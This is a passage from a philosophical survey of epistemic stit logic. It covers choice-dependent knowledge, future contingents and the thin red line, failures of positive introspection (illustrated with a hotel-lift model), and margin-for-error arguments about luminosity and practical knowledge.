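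In his thesis, Duijf calls K itself ex interim knowledge, because it is private to the agent and depends on the agent's choice. He does not impose the own-action condition either, so his agents can know ex interim that another agent is bringing about something that is not settled. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen find this too permissive. Both accounts allow for such knowledge, so the disagreement is largely about what to call it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen have a stronger objection to Lorini, Longin and Mayor, whose agents can know even ex ante what others are bringing about. In the coin game, the starting relation could link h1 only to h2. The bettor would then know, before naming a side, how the other player was laying the coin, even though she was laying it at that moment.

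### Knowing which action one performs

The own-action condition limits how much agents know about the course of events, but it does not require them to know which action they are performing. In Lorini, Longin and Mayor's system, an agent always knows ex interim what type of action it is performing, because the ex interim relation links only indices where the agent performs the same type of action.

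Ramírez Abarca and Broersen reject this requirement, as they do in kstit, because it rules out an agent who handles one of two detonators without knowing which. They add that under the requirement, an agent who knows ex ante everything that is settled must know every effect of its action. Such an agent knows which moment it is at and which type of action it is performing, and these two facts together determine what its choice guarantees. In their own system, an agent can know exactly what situation it is in and still cut a wire without noticing which one.

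Ramírez Abarca stresses that neither condition implies the other. A bettor who sees the coin go down as he names heads knows which bet he is placing, but he violates the own-action condition because he also knows how the coin lies. If he instead blurts out a side without hearing himself, and knows nothing about the coin, he satisfies the own-action condition but doesn't know which bet he has placed.

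## Can knowledge differ when nothing in the present differs?

Every account on which an agent's knowledge varies with its choice faces the same difficulty, including those that confine such knowledge to one stage of a decision. A moment is a snapshot of the whole world, including the agent's mind. Both h1 and h2 pass through the moment when the traveller is at the fork, so the state of every cell in her brain at that moment is the same on both. If what she knows is a fact about her mind at that moment, it is hard to see how she could know something on h1 that she does not know on h2.

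As an argument, the objection has two premises:

1. What an agent knows at a moment depends only on how things are at that moment.
2. How things are at a moment is the same on every history through it.

So what an agent knows at a moment is the same on every history through that moment, which is the principle Kφ → □Kφ. The objection applies to anything worth calling knowledge, so adding a separate operator for what the agent knows in choosing does not avoid it. A defender of choice-dependent knowledge can deny premise 1 or premise 2. Someone who accepts both can still say that the agent knows what it has chosen, but only immediately after the choice.

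### Knowledge that depends on the future

Premise 1 is false for much ordinary knowledge. A sleeping man knows that his car is in the drive. If someone steals it, he no longer knows this, although nothing in his mind has changed. Knowledge implies truth, so it depends on facts outside the knower. An objector can answer that the theft changes the present state of the world, whereas the traveller's left turn lies in the future.

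William of Ockham faced a similar problem about God in the fourteenth century. Malpass and Wawer (2012), in *A future for the thin red line*, reconstruct it from two assumptions. God is omniscient, so if φ will happen, God knows that it will. God is also infallible, so if God knows that φ will happen, it is not possible that it won't. Together these imply that whatever will happen is necessary, and that nobody is free to do otherwise. Ockham answered that infallibility requires only □(Kφ → φ) (necessarily, whatever God knows is true), not Kφ → □φ (whatever God knows is necessary).

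Moment-determinate knowledge satisfies the second formula. So anyone who applies the objection to every possible knower must conclude that if the future is open, no being knows all of it.

Ockham's distinction is not enough by itself. He also needs God's knowledge of the future to be unsettled, because if it is already settled that God knows φ, then □Kφ is true, and together with □(Kφ → φ) it implies □φ. Arthur Prior found a basis for this in Ockham's treatment of sentences about the past. As Malpass and Wawer explain, "That was my last cigarette" is in the past tense, but it is true only if the speaker never smokes again. Prior said that such sentences have a "trace of futurity", and he exempted them from the rule that the past is settled. "She knows that she will go left" is in the present tense, but it also has a trace of futurity, because it is true only if she goes left.

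This reply works for the traveller who decided at breakfast to go left, since only the truth of her belief differs between the histories, but not for one who decides at the fork. The second traveller is supposed to know on h1 that she will go left, and on h2 that she will go right. If her mind were the same on both histories, she would have to believe both things at once.

The objector can therefore restate the argument in terms of belief. A belief can be false, so whether the traveller believes she will go left does not depend on whether she goes left. If her beliefs at the fork are the same on every history, she cannot know on each history which way she is going.

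### Whether the choice is part of the present

In standard stit theory, the traveller is doing different things on the two histories at the moment of choice. The formula [i stit]L ("she sees to it that she will turn left") is true at m/h1 and false at m/h2. Deciding is a mental act, so if what she is doing can differ between the histories, her state of mind can too.

Standard stit theory already rejects premise 2. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'*, points out that in this theory even a sentence with no operators can be true on one history through a moment and false on another. The theory needs this because it treats actions as taking effect instantly. Horty and Pacuit work within standard stit theory, so they cannot defend moment-determinate knowledge merely by saying that the histories share a present. They need a further reason, such as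 that K stands for the information an agent deliberates with.

An objector might conclude that standard stit theory is wrong about the present, because a snapshot of the traveller would not show her deciding, just as a photograph of a runner shows where she is but not that she is running. But some facts about an instant are not visible in a snapshot. Physicists say that a ball has a certain velocity at noon, even though that velocity depends on where the ball is just before and just after noon. Likewise, one could say that the traveller is deciding to go left at m because of the process that begins there.

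The comparison is imperfect because we can calculate a smoothly rolling ball's velocity from where it was before noon, but h1 and h2 are identical up to m. The traveller is more like a ball at the instant a bat hits it. The ball has one velocity just before the impact and another just after, and it isn't obvious that we should assign it either one at the instant of impact. Calling her decision part of the present is a reasonable convention, but the objector doesn't have to adopt it.

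The reply also explains only differences in knowledge that correspond to differences in the agent's own choice. Suppose the left-hand road forks again at a village, where two histories, h1a and h1b, separate. The traveller makes the same choice at the first fork on both histories. If she knew something at the first fork on h1a but not on h1b, the reply could not explain the difference.

The own-action condition rules out such differences by linking all the indices within a single choice. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen reject the condition so that Luther can know which wire Benji is about to cut. Luther may be making the same choice whichever wire Benji cuts, so they have to defend this knowledge by appealing to the fact that knowledge depends on truth.

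### Choices that take effect at the next moment

If nobody does anything in an instant, it is natural to let choices take effect afterwards, as they do in Broersen's next-moment version of stit. There, [α]φ means that agent α's present choice guarantees φ at the next moment, which was written [i stit]Xφ before. Broersen argues that acting involves some effort or process, which takes time, and that computer scientists usually model actions in this way. He also has a technical reason, which is that no finite set of axioms captures the standard logic of group action, and that this logic is undecidable, meaning that no mechanical procedure can determine which of its formulas are valid. He proves that a finite list of axiom schemas is complete for his own logic.

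In this version, the histories through a moment can agree on every fact about the present that does not involve action. Broersen considered requiring this, as an earlier system did, but left the requirement out because it would complicate the completeness proof without adding anything essential.

Let n1 be the moment after m on h1a and h1b, let n2 be the moment after m on h2, and let L now mean "she is on the left-hand road". L is settled at n1, and its negation is settled at n2. The traveller can know L at n1 but not at n2 without conflict with the objection, because n1 and n2 are different moments and snapshots of them would look different.

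Broersen's axioms imply that an agent's knowledge of what its choice brings about always becomes settled in this way:

K[α]φ → X□Kφ

If the agent knows that its choice guarantees φ at the next moment, then at the next moment it is settled that the agent knows φ. The derivation uses three axioms about action:

- Know-X: KXφ → K[α]φ. An agent knows about the next moment only what it knows its own choice to guarantee. This is the own-action condition applied to the next moment.
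- Rec-Eff: K[α]φ → XKφ. If an agent knowingly brings about φ, then at the next moment it knows φ. Broersen intends this for idealised agents that do not forget.
- NCUH: [α]φ → X□φ. Whatever a choice guarantees at the next moment is settled there, because a choice can't separate histories that are still together at the next moment.

It also uses the S5 principles for knowledge:

1. Suppose that K[α]φ is true. By positive introspection, the agent knows this, so KK[α]φ is true.
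2. Rec-Eff is a law of the logic, so the agent knows it. Since agents know the consequences of what they know, KXKφ follows from KK[α]φ.
3. Applying Know-X to the sentence Kφ gives K[α]Kφ.
4. Knowledge implies truth, so [α]Kφ is true. The agent's choice guarantees that it will know φ.
5. Applying NCUH to the sentence Kφ gives X□Kφ.

A small change to the traveller's case shows why Know-X is necessary. Suppose that at both m and n1, ~ links the index on h1a only to itself, but links the index on h1b to the corresponding index on h2. K is still an S5 operator, and Rec-Eff and NCUH still hold for her choice at m. At m/h1a, she knows that her choice puts her on the left-hand road. At n1, she knows on h1a, but not on h1b, that she is on that road. Whether she knows which road she is on would then depend on which way she will leave the village, which is absurd. Know-X rules this out by linking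 h1a to h1b at m. The result can also fail without positive introspection, because she could know at m/h1a what her choice guarantees but be unable to rule out m/h1b, where she does not know it.

The derivation doesn't answer the objection, because it starts from the kind of knowledge that the objection rules out. K[α]L is true at m/h1a but false at m/h2, where her choice does not put her on the left-hand road, and Broersen intends K to vary in this way. The derivation shows only that her knowledge of what she is bringing about stops depending on her choice as soon as the choice has taken effect.

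To answer the objection, one would have to keep K the same on all histories through m and describe the traveller with [α]KL instead. This formula means that her choice guarantees that she will know, at the next moment, that she is on the left-hand road. It can be true at m/h1a even if K is moment-determinate throughout the tree.

But [α]Kφ is also true of people who do things unknowingly and find out at once. Suppose two people each press "a" on a keyboard, one deliberately and one absent-mindedly, and both see the letter appear at the next moment. Each has made a choice that guarantees she will know she typed an "a", but only the first typed it knowingly. The first person's later knowledge seems to come from her decision and the second's from the screen, but K represents only what an agent knows, not how she knows it.

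If time is continuous, there is no next moment after m. The traveller then knows at every later moment on that road that she is going left, and the only question is whether she also knows it at m itself. That single instant matters in stit theory because m is the last moment at which she can still go right, though it would hardly matter in a theory of how people make decisions. If she knows only afterwards that she is going left, she never knows it while she could do otherwise, and the argument for choice-dependent knowledge fails.

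### What "she knows" means before the choice

Suppose K does vary with the choice, and a friend watching the traveller at m says, "She knows that she will go left." This is true at m/h1 and false at m/h2, and nothing at m determines which history to use, just as with the traveller's own "I will turn left".

One suggestion, which Malpass and Wawer attribute to John Burgess, is that the relevant history is the one the speaker has in mind as the course events will take. They object with an example in which Samantha bets on a horse and says it will win, while thinking of a history on which it does. The horse comes last. On this suggestion, she spoke the truth even though she lost the bet. If her friend said the horse would lose, while thinking of a history on which it did, they would both have spoken the truth. Similarly, two people watching the traveller could both be right if one said the traveller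 knows she will go left and the other said she knows she will go right.

The traveller's choice cannot determine the history, because she chooses left on h1 and right on h2, and so which choice she is making is defined only relative to a history.

Belnap, Perloff and Xu deny that any history through an open moment is the actual one. According to Malpass and Wawer, the three compare "The coin will land heads" with "x is brindle", which has no truth value until someone specifies what x is. Unlike "x is brindle", a prediction commits its speaker, and later events prove the speaker right or wrong. Belnap, in *(Some) papers and publications*, an annotated list of his own work, describes this as a double time reference, meaning that at a later moment it is settled that the sentence was true at the earlier one.

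The account also covers the friend's remark. The own-action condition guarantees that the traveller's knowledge at m is the same on all histories belonging to her choice of the left-hand road. So once she is on that road, it is settled that she knew at m that she would take it.

Malpass and Wawer object that "x is brindle" tells a listener nothing, whereas someone who trusts the speaker can bet on "The coin will land heads". They think a speaker's later vindication is irrelevant to whether the statement was true. Their objection has some force here too. A listener who trusts the friend learns straight away from his remark that the traveller will go left and that she will not do so unknowingly.

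They prefer to mark one history in the tree as the actual one, called the thin red line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Future Contingents* trace the name to a London *Times* report from the Crimean War. If h1 is the line, "she knows that she will go left" is simply true at m, though she could still go right. Malpass and Wawer cite Peter Øhrstrøm, who developed the modern theory in the 1980s, for the view that the theory is closer than Prior's semantics to what Ockham believed. For Ockham, a prediction is true or false without reference to a chosen history, and God knows whether it is true.

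Belnap and Mitchell Green argued in 1994 that positing such a line means giving up objective indeterminism. That seems too strong, since a history can be actual without being the only possible one. Nor does the line imply that people can foresee the future. The encyclopedia's notes report a joking suggestion in Belnap, Perloff and Xu's book that the line should be infrared, and so invisible to people. The harder problem concerns moments that are not on the line. If the traveller had gone right and come to another fork, the line would not determine whether she knew which way she was turning there. Malpass and Wawer's final proposal combines the line with Thomason's method of evaluating a sentence on all the histories through a moment, and they believe that it answers the main objection. In a later paper, *Back to the actual future* (2018), Wawer and Malpass blame misconceptions of the line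 for both faulty accounts of the future tense and questionable criticisms of the idea.

Marking one history as actual makes choice-dependent knowledge sound less strange. The traveller knows that she will go left, and she would have known something else if she had chosen differently. But marking a history does not answer the objection that knowledge cannot differ when nothing in the present differs, because the mark is not part of the present either.

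Thomason's method can also be used without a line. KL is then neither true nor false at m, because it is true on h1 and false on h2. But if she knows on each history which way she is going, KL ∨ KR is true on both, so "she knows which way she is going" is already true at m. This agrees with part of what the objector says, because it is a settled fact about her present mind that she is not choosing unawares, as a sleepwalker might, and only what she knows about her direction is unsettled.

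The drawback is that KL ∨ KR is true although neither KL nor KR is. It is also unclear how confident the friend should be. In *The Modal Future*, Cariani says that he can reasonably be about 50 per cent confident that a fair coin about to be tossed will land heads. Likewise, a friend who thinks the traveller is equally likely to go left or right, and is sure that she knows which she is choosing, should be about 50 per cent confident that she knows she will go left. But if he accepts Thomason's account, he is certain that this is not yet true, so it is odd for him to be half confident of it.

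Todd (2021), in *The Open Future*, argues that all sentences about the undetermined future are false. If so, "she will go left" and "she will go right" are both false at the fork, and since knowledge implies truth, she knows neither. Unlike Thomason's account, this view makes "she knows which way she is going" false.

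## When knowing does not imply knowing that one knows

An agent whose knowledge varies with its choice can still always know what it knows, as the traveller's case showed. Positive introspection (Kφ → KKφ) requires only that ~ is transitive, so it holds in every system where ~ is an equivalence relation on indices, including Broersen's and that of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen.

The principle can fail for operators that combine K with something else. Three of these operators represent kinds of knowledge: □K (what an agent would know whatever it chose), K[i stit] (knowingly doing) and kstit. Timothy Williamson has also argued that the principle fails for knowledge itself, but for reasons unrelated to choice.

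### A guest who does not know her floor

A half-awake guest stands by the lift in a hotel with three floors. Each floor has a left button and a right button. She presses one and notices only how it feels, but she knows how every button in the hotel feels. Let p be "she is upstairs", which is true on the top and middle floors. The relation ~ links two indices exactly when the button she presses feels the same at both, so it is an equivalence relation.

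| Index | Floor | Button | Feel | Linked to | p | Kp | □Kp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1/h1 | top | left | smooth | itself, m2/h3 | true | true | true |
| m1/h2 | top | right | rough | itself | true | true | true |
| m2/h3 | middle | right | smooth | itself, m1/h1 | true | true | false |
| m2/h4 | middle | left | cold | itself, m3/h5 | true | false | false |
| m3/h5 | ground | left | cold | itself, m2/h4 | false | false | false |
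| m3/h6 | ground | right | ridged | itself | false | false | false |

Suppose she is on the top floor and presses the left button. It feels smooth, so she must be on the top or middle floor, and either way she is upstairs. Kp is therefore true at m1/h1. It is also true at m2/h3, the only other index she cannot rule out, so KKp is true at m1/h1.

If she had pressed the right button instead, it would have felt rough, and she would have known that she was on the top floor. So □Kp is true, meaning that she knows she is upstairs whichever button she presses. But for all she knows, she is on the middle floor and has pressed the right button. The left button there is cold, and if she had pressed it, she could not have ruled out the ground floor. □Kp is therefore false at m2/h3. This makes K□Kp false at m1/h1, since she does not know that she would know she is upstairs whichever button she pressed,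 and □K□Kp is false too.

The order of the operators matters here. □KKp is true at m1/h1, because she would know that she knew p whichever button she pressed. But K□Kp is false there, because she does not know that she would know p whichever button she pressed.

In the same model, [i kstit]p does not imply [i kstit][i kstit]p. The formula [i kstit]p is true when p would be true at every moment she cannot rule out if she performed the same type of action there. At m1/h1 those moments are the top and middle floors, and the action is pressing the left button. She is upstairs in both cases, so [i kstit]p is true. At m2/h4, where she presses the left button on the middle floor, she cannot rule out the ground floor, so [i kstit]p is false. Since m2/h4 is one of the indices used to evaluate kstit at m1/h1, [i kstit][i kstit]p is false at m1/h1.

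### When two steps make one transitive relation

To evaluate □Kφ, we take two steps from the current index. The first goes to any index at the same moment, and the second follows a link of ~. Each step uses an equivalence relation, but their composition may not be transitive. In the hotel, one such pair of steps leads from m1/h1 to m2/h3 (staying put, then following the link between the smooth buttons), and another leads from m2/h3 to m3/h5 by way of m2/h4. But no such pair leads from m1/h1 to m3/h5.

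A general result gives the condition for this. Let R and S be equivalence relations, and let "R then S" relate x to z when some y is R-related to x and S-related to z. "R then S" is transitive exactly when R and S commute, meaning that "R then S" and "S then R" relate the same pairs.

1. Suppose that R and S commute. Going through "R then S" twice means taking four steps: R, S, R, S. Since the order of the middle two steps makes no difference, we can replace them with R and then S, which gives R, R, S, S. Two R-steps make one R-step, and two S-steps make one S-step, so "R then S" already relates the starting point to the end point.
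2. Conversely, suppose that "R then S" is transitive, that x is S-related to y, and that y is R-related to z. Every point is related to itself by both relations, so "R then S" relates x to y (by standing still and then taking the S-step) and y to z (by taking the R-step and then standing still). By transitivity it relates x to z. So every pair related by "S then R" is also related by "R then S". Because R and S are symmetric, reading all the steps backwards gives the converse.

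If R and S commute, "R then S" is also symmetric, so it is an equivalence relation and the combined operator obeys all the principles of S5.

If the combined relation is not transitive, positive introspection fails for some sentence. Suppose the relation holds from x to y and from y to z, but not from x to z. Let φ be true at exactly the indices that the relation reaches from x. Then □Kφ is true at x but false at y, so □K□Kφ is false at x.

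### Knowing something whatever one chooses

For □K, the two relations commute exactly when ~ satisfies this condition:

If m/h ~ m′/h′, then for every history h₂ through m there is a history h₂′ through m′ such that m/h₂ ~ m′/h₂′.

If the agent cannot rule out one moment from some index at another, then every index at either moment has a link to some index at the other. Logicians call this uniformity of historical possibility, and it corresponds to the formula ◇Kφ → K◇φ. So □K obeys positive introspection under every assignment of truth values exactly when ◇Kφ → K◇φ is valid. Given that K and □ both obey S5, two other formulas express the same condition, and all three fail in the hotel:

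- ◇Kφ → K◇φ. If the agent could choose in such a way that it would know φ, then it knows that φ is possible. This fails when the guest presses the cold button on the middle floor. If she had pressed the smooth one, she would have known that she was upstairs, but for all she knows she is on the ground floor, where being upstairs is not possible.
- K□φ → □Kφ. If the agent knows that φ is settled, then it would know φ whatever it chose. This fails when she presses the smooth button on the middle floor. She knows it is settled that she is upstairs, but would not have known she was upstairs if she had pressed the cold button.
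- □Kφ → K□φ. If the agent would know φ whatever it chose, then it knows that φ is settled. This fails on the top floor when she presses the smooth button and φ is the sentence Kp.

The condition ◇Kφ → K◇φ is equivalent to a version about ability, ◇K[i stit]φ → K◇[i stit]φ, which says that if the agent has a choice by which it would knowingly do φ, then it knows that it has a choice that guarantees φ. The ability version follows from the original condition by substituting [i stit]φ for φ. For the converse, assume the ability version, suppose that ◇Kφ is true, and let ψ be "the agent's choice leaves φ possible". Since φ implies ψ, ◇Kψ is true. Since ψ has the same truth value throughout any one choice, it is equivalent to [i stit]ψ, so the ability version gives K◇ψ. And since ψ implies ◇φ, K◇φ is true.

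Settled knowledge is sufficient for the condition. If ~ links all the indices at each moment, then □K is equivalent to K, so one satisfies positive introspection if and only if the other does. □K can therefore fail to iterate only if some knowledge depends on the agent's choice. But such dependence doesn't guarantee that □K fails to iterate, because the condition also holds in models formed by removing Horty and Pacuit's labels, provided that the original models satisfy settled knowledge and the agent has the same action types available at moments it cannot tell apart.

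Without that last proviso, □K can fail to iterate even for someone who knows exactly what he is doing. Take the hidden game with the changed rules, in which the bettor may pass but not bet on heads if the coin is tails up. Let ~ link his two bets on tails, and otherwise link each index only to itself. If the coin is heads up, he knows that he is not passing, whichever side he bets on. But if he bets on tails, he does not know that he would know this whatever he did, because for all he knows the coin is tails up and he could have passed.

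The extra □ in Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's formula for ex ante knowledge, □K□Xφ, solves the problem in this game but not in the guest's case. Leaving X aside, □K□p is true on the top floor and false on the middle floor. When the guest is on the top floor, she cannot rule out being on the middle floor, so she has ex ante knowledge that p without having ex ante knowledge that she has it. Their definition of the models requires only that ~ be an equivalence relation and satisfy the "no forget" condition, which does not exclude the guest's case.

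The formula describes the guest correctly. She doesn't know that the other button would have told her that she was upstairs, and an account on which she automatically knew it would credit her with information she has no way of getting. One might still object to defining ex ante knowledge with □. People are supposed to deliberate with their ex ante knowledge, and the guest cannot tell which of the things she knows belong to it. It also seems odd that introspection about what she knows apart from her choice should depend on what she could find out by choosing. But □Kp is better read as a fact about her knowledge, that it would survive a different choice, than as a state of mind she is in before choosing. Someone who wants an operator for that state of mind can give it a separate relation between moments. If that relation is an equivalence relation, the operator will obey positive introspection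 however much K varies.

### Knowingly doing, and the kstit operator

For K[i stit], the two steps are a link of ~ followed by a move to any history in the same choice. In the hotel model as it stands, every choice contains a single history, so the second step always stays at the same history. K[i stit] is therefore equivalent to K, and positive introspection holds.

Suppose each floor has a single cord instead of two buttons, and chance determines how the cord feels when she pulls it. The histories and links stay the same, but the guest has only one choice on each floor. If she is on the top floor and the cord feels smooth, she cannot rule out the middle floor. On both floors it is settled that she is upstairs, and under the Chellas operator any choice guarantees what is settled, so K[i stit]p is true. But on the middle floor, pulling the cord does not guarantee that she knows she is upstairs,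 because the cord might have felt cold. So K[i stit]K[i stit]p is false on the top floor.

She still knows that her choice guarantees p. Because K is an S5 operator, she also knows that she knows it, so KK[i stit]p is true. The longer formula fails only because, beyond introspection, it requires her to know that her choice guaranteed her knowledge. But for all she knows, the cord felt smooth by luck.

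The own-action condition rules out such cases because it makes K[i stit] equivalent to K. The condition is sufficient for positive introspection but not necessary. For example, an agent who could distinguish all indices would violate it whenever one of the agent's choices contained two histories. But K[i stit] would then be equivalent to [i stit], which is an S5 operator, so positive introspection would still hold.

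The failure of kstit is harder to defend as a description of the guest. When she presses the smooth button on the top floor, kstit includes m2/h4, where she presses the left button on the middle floor. She can rule this index out because that button is cold. Kstit also leaves out m2/h3, which she can't rule out because the smooth button on the middle floor is on the right. Negative introspection fails too. Let q be "she is not pressing the left button on the top floor". In the kstit sense, she does not know q at m1/h1, where it is false, but she does know it at m2/h4, so at m1/h1 she does not know that she does not know q.

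These results show that the clause is unsuitable for a relation that already contains information about the agent's action. Horty and Pacuit therefore have a good reason to treat ~ as a relation between moments. If ~ links all the indices at each moment, kstit quantifies over exactly those indices that ~ links to the current one and at which the agent performs the same type of action. Both conditions are equivalence relations, and the intersection of two equivalence relations is also an equivalence relation, so kstit obeys S5.

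This requires less than a relation between moments. If ~ commutes with the relation of sharing a moment, then their composition, which follows a link of ~ and then moves to any index at the same moment, is an equivalence relation. It remains one if related indices must also have the same type. But relating moments is simpler, and it suits Horty and Pacuit's use of K for the information an agent has apart from its action.

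### Knowledge with a margin for error

The guest can tell by touch exactly which kind of button she is pressing. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson questions whether positive introspection holds at all for people who can't tell things apart so exactly. Cohen restates his argument in *Dynamic Introspection* (2021), a Stanford doctoral thesis, using the example of a clock with no hour or minute marks.

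The clock shows 12:17, and an observer looks at it from a distance. She can see roughly where the minute hand is, but her eyesight has a margin of error of one minute. Let pᵢ be "the hand is at minute i". The argument has three premises:

1. K¬p₀. After looking, she knows that the hand is not at minute 0.
2. K(K¬pᵢ → ¬pᵢ₊₁), for every i. She knows that if she knows the hand is not at a given minute, then it is not at the next minute either.
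3. Kφ → KKφ, for every φ.

By premises 1 and 3, she knows that she knows the hand is not at 0. By premise 2, she knows that if she knows the hand is not at 0, it is not at 1. Assuming that she knows the consequences of what she knows, she knows it is not at 1. The same reasoning shows that she knows it is not at 2, and so on up to 17. But the hand is at 17, so she cannot know that it is not there. Williamson rejects premise 3.

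He bases premise 2 on the idea that knowledge requires safety. Suppose the hand is at 16 and she believes that it is not at 15. She cannot tell these positions apart by eye, so if it had been at 15, she would still have believed, wrongly, that it was not. Her belief could too easily have been false to count as knowledge. She can work this out by thinking about her own eyesight, which is why he states the premise as something she knows.

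In Cohen's model for Williamson's conclusion, the relation links each minute to itself and to its two neighbours, so it is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. At 12:17 the observer knows that the hand is at 16, 17 or 18, so she knows that it is not at 15. If the hand had been at 16, she could not have ruled out 15. For all she knows, it is at 16, so she does not know that she knows it is not at 15. Suppose that all sixty positions were equally likely before she looked. Given what she knows at 12:17, the probability that the hand is at 16, 17 or 18 is 1, but the probability that she knows this is only 1/3, because she knows it only if the hand is at 17.

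The clock example involves no choice, and the single relation that defines K is not transitive. In the hotel example, each relation is transitive but their combination is not. Someone could accept Williamson's argument while denying that knowledge ever depends on choice, or reject his argument while agreeing that □K sometimes fails to iterate.

Cohen defends positive introspection by pointing out that premise 2 is true only of a particular source of knowledge. Suppose the hand is at 17 and a truthful oracle tells the observer that the time is not between 12:00 and 12:16. She then knows that the hand is not at 16. So the margin of error limits only what she learns by looking. Williamson's argument uses the same operator K throughout and does not represent the act of looking.

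Cohen adds an operator [e], where [e]φ means roughly that φ is true as a result of the agent's having the accurate experience that e. On this account, after looking, the observer can know that the hand is at 16, 17 or 18 and know that she knows it. But a principle Cohen calls dynamic introspection, [p]Kp → K[p]Kp, fails. According to this principle, if observing p would leave her knowing p, then she already knows that it would.

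One objection is that she could then work out the exact time. If she knows that she has learned only that the hand is at 16, 17 or 18, and that her eyesight always leaves a margin of one minute on each side, she can infer that the hand is at 17. Someone who follows Cohen can reply that this inference requires her to know how each position of the hand affects what she learns, which an agent without dynamic introspection may not know. This seems plausible for eyesight, since few people could say which positions they would confuse from a given distance. On this account, the observer is like the hotel guest in that she knows what she knows but does not know in advance what she would learn.

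Others dispute other parts of the argument. Cohen mentions Neta and Rohrbaugh, who reject safety as a condition on knowledge, and lists Stalnaker, Greco, and Das and Salow among recent defenders of positive introspection. One could also deny that people know all the consequences of what they know, but that too is incompatible with the S5 account of K.

### Sisyphus and the dirty water

Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. Positive introspection implies that knowledge is luminous. In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, Piñeros Glasscock applies the margin-for-error argument to Anscombe's claim that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that they are doing it intentionally. He calls this claim the Practical Knowledge Principle, and it implies that intentional action is luminous.

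In his example, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from a river. At noon the water is clean, but it gets dirtier so slowly that Sisyphus can't notice any change from one moment to the next, and by midnight it is much dirtier than the floors. Sisyphus is good at mopping and concentrates on it throughout. At noon he is cleaning the floors intentionally and knows it. At midnight he is still mopping, but knows he is only making the floors dirtier.

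Divide the time into milliseconds. Piñeros Glasscock argues as follows:

1. If Sisyphus knows at one millisecond that he is cleaning the floors, then he is still cleaning them at the next. Otherwise his belief would have been too close to a false one to count as knowledge.
2. If he is cleaning them intentionally, he knows that he is. This is the Practical Knowledge Principle.
3. At noon he knows that he is cleaning them, so by premise 1 he is cleaning them a millisecond later. By premise 2 he then knows it, so he is cleaning them a millisecond after that.
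4. Repeating this step often enough shows that he is cleaning the floors at midnight, which is false.

Piñeros Glasscock concludes that people sometimes do things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them. The argument does not rely on intuitions about odd cases such as Davidson's carbon copier. Defenders of the view that intentional action requires such knowledge already have ways to explain those cases away.

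Those defenders often point out that people can be doing something they never finish. Perhaps Sisyphus is still cleaning the floors at midnight, only without success. Piñeros Glasscock replies that the surroundings limit what anyone can be doing. A person cannot be crossing a road in a desert if the nearest road is many kilometres away, and nobody cleans a floor with filth. Some philosophers also reply to Williamson that certain beliefs about one's own mind are true whenever one holds them and so don't need a margin for error. Defenders can't use this reply, because whether someone is cleaning a floor depends on whether the water is clean, and believing that one is cleaning doesn't change that.

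A reply closer to Anscombe is that Sisyphus settles what he is doing by intending it. When the water gets too dirty, he stops intending to clean and so stops believing that he is cleaning, which means he is never wrong. Piñeros Glasscock answers with Anscombe's example of a director who puts up a building by giving orders from a distance, without seeing it or receiving reports. Suppose that the electrician obeys every order but all the other workers ignore theirs. The director's beliefs about the electrician are true only by luck, because he would form the same kind of belief about the other workers and be wrong. He therefore doesn't know what the electrician is doing, even though his orders get the wiring done.

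He adds that someone may be unable to tell whether she intends to do something or merely hopes to, and that a belief based on a hope could easily have been false. This answer is less decisive because it assumes that beliefs based on hopes are similar enough to beliefs based on intentions to make beliefs based on intentions unsafe. Someone who thinks intentions are a special source of knowledge could deny that.

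*Comment on Action and Luminosity* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2018) raises a different doubt. Arguments against luminosity assume that finding out whether something is so does not affect whether it is so. That is reasonable for the position of a clock hand, but attending to what one is doing may change what one does. Piñeros Glasscock's paper guards against this by having Sisyphus attend to his mopping all day, so that he never has to start attending in order to find out. His attention may also improve his mopping, but it has no effect on the river.

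### Weaker claims about knowing what one does

Davidson held that an agent knows what it is doing under at least one description. Piñeros Glasscock argues against this too. In the example, scientists give a person a drug that will gradually stop her from moving her fingers, blindfold her, and ask her to keep moving one finger. At noon she knows that she is moving it. By five o'clock she isn't moving it, though it feels to her as if she is, and she knows that she isn't because the scientists told her what would happen. In between, she goes through a series like that of Sisyphus, and "moving a finger" seems to be the most basic description of what she is doing.

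A defender could retreat to "trying to move a finger", so Piñeros Glasscock describes a tired patient who keeps trying to move her finger until she falls asleep. Her commitment fades until she is no longer trying, and near the end she may be trying without knowing it. *Action and Luminosity*, an earlier and shorter version of his argument on the Blog of the APA, has a similar case about intention. Someone firmly decides at noon to go to a party at nine, spends the afternoon thinking about it, and very slowly loses the will to go. If intending always implied knowing that one intends, the same reasoning would show that at nine he still intends to go, when in fact he no longer does.

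Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, defend a condition that links knowledge and intentional action without making either luminous. On their view, whenever people do something intentionally, they know that they are doing it, because they know how to do it, but they need not know that they are doing it intentionally. This blocks the argument about Sisyphus as it stands. If he knows that he is cleaning, the margin for error implies only that he is still cleaning a millisecond later, and the new condition guarantees him knowledge of this only if he is still cleaning intentionally. To restore the argument, one would have to show that he cleans intentionally for as long as he cleans at all. A defender of the condition could reply that once the water is nearly as dirty as the floor, any cleaning he does is too much a matter of luck to be intentional.

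Piñeros Glasscock still thinks that action and knowledge are closely connected, and compares acting with seeing. Someone who looks at the only real barn in a field of fakes sees a barn, but does not know that it is a barn, because she could easily have been looking at a fake. But seeing normally gives people knowledge, and perhaps that is its function. The will may likewise have the function of giving people knowledge of what they do, even though it sometimes fails.

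This affects stit logic most directly through kstit, under which an agent always knows which type of action it is performing. The Sisyphus case alone is not a counterexample, because Horty and Pacuit's conditions rule out "clean the floor" as an action type. It would be available at some moments and unavailable at others that he cannot distinguish from them. Horty and Pacuit could instead choose the type "push the mop" and treat the cleaning as an effect that he may or may not know about. The tired patient is harder to handle, since no more basic type seems to be left once trying itself is in doubt.

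An S5 operator without action types can represent an agent who is unsure what it is doing, but it cannot represent knowledge that fades gradually. If ~ linked each millisecond of Sisyphus's mopping to the next, then by transitivity it would link noon to midnight, and he would not know at noon that he was cleaning. To let him know it at noon, the modeller has to pick two neighbouring milliseconds and stipulate that he can tell them apart. That is harmless for a bettor choosing between heads and tails, where nothing changes gradually, but it is wrong for Sisyphus, who cannot tell any two neighbouring milliseconds apart.

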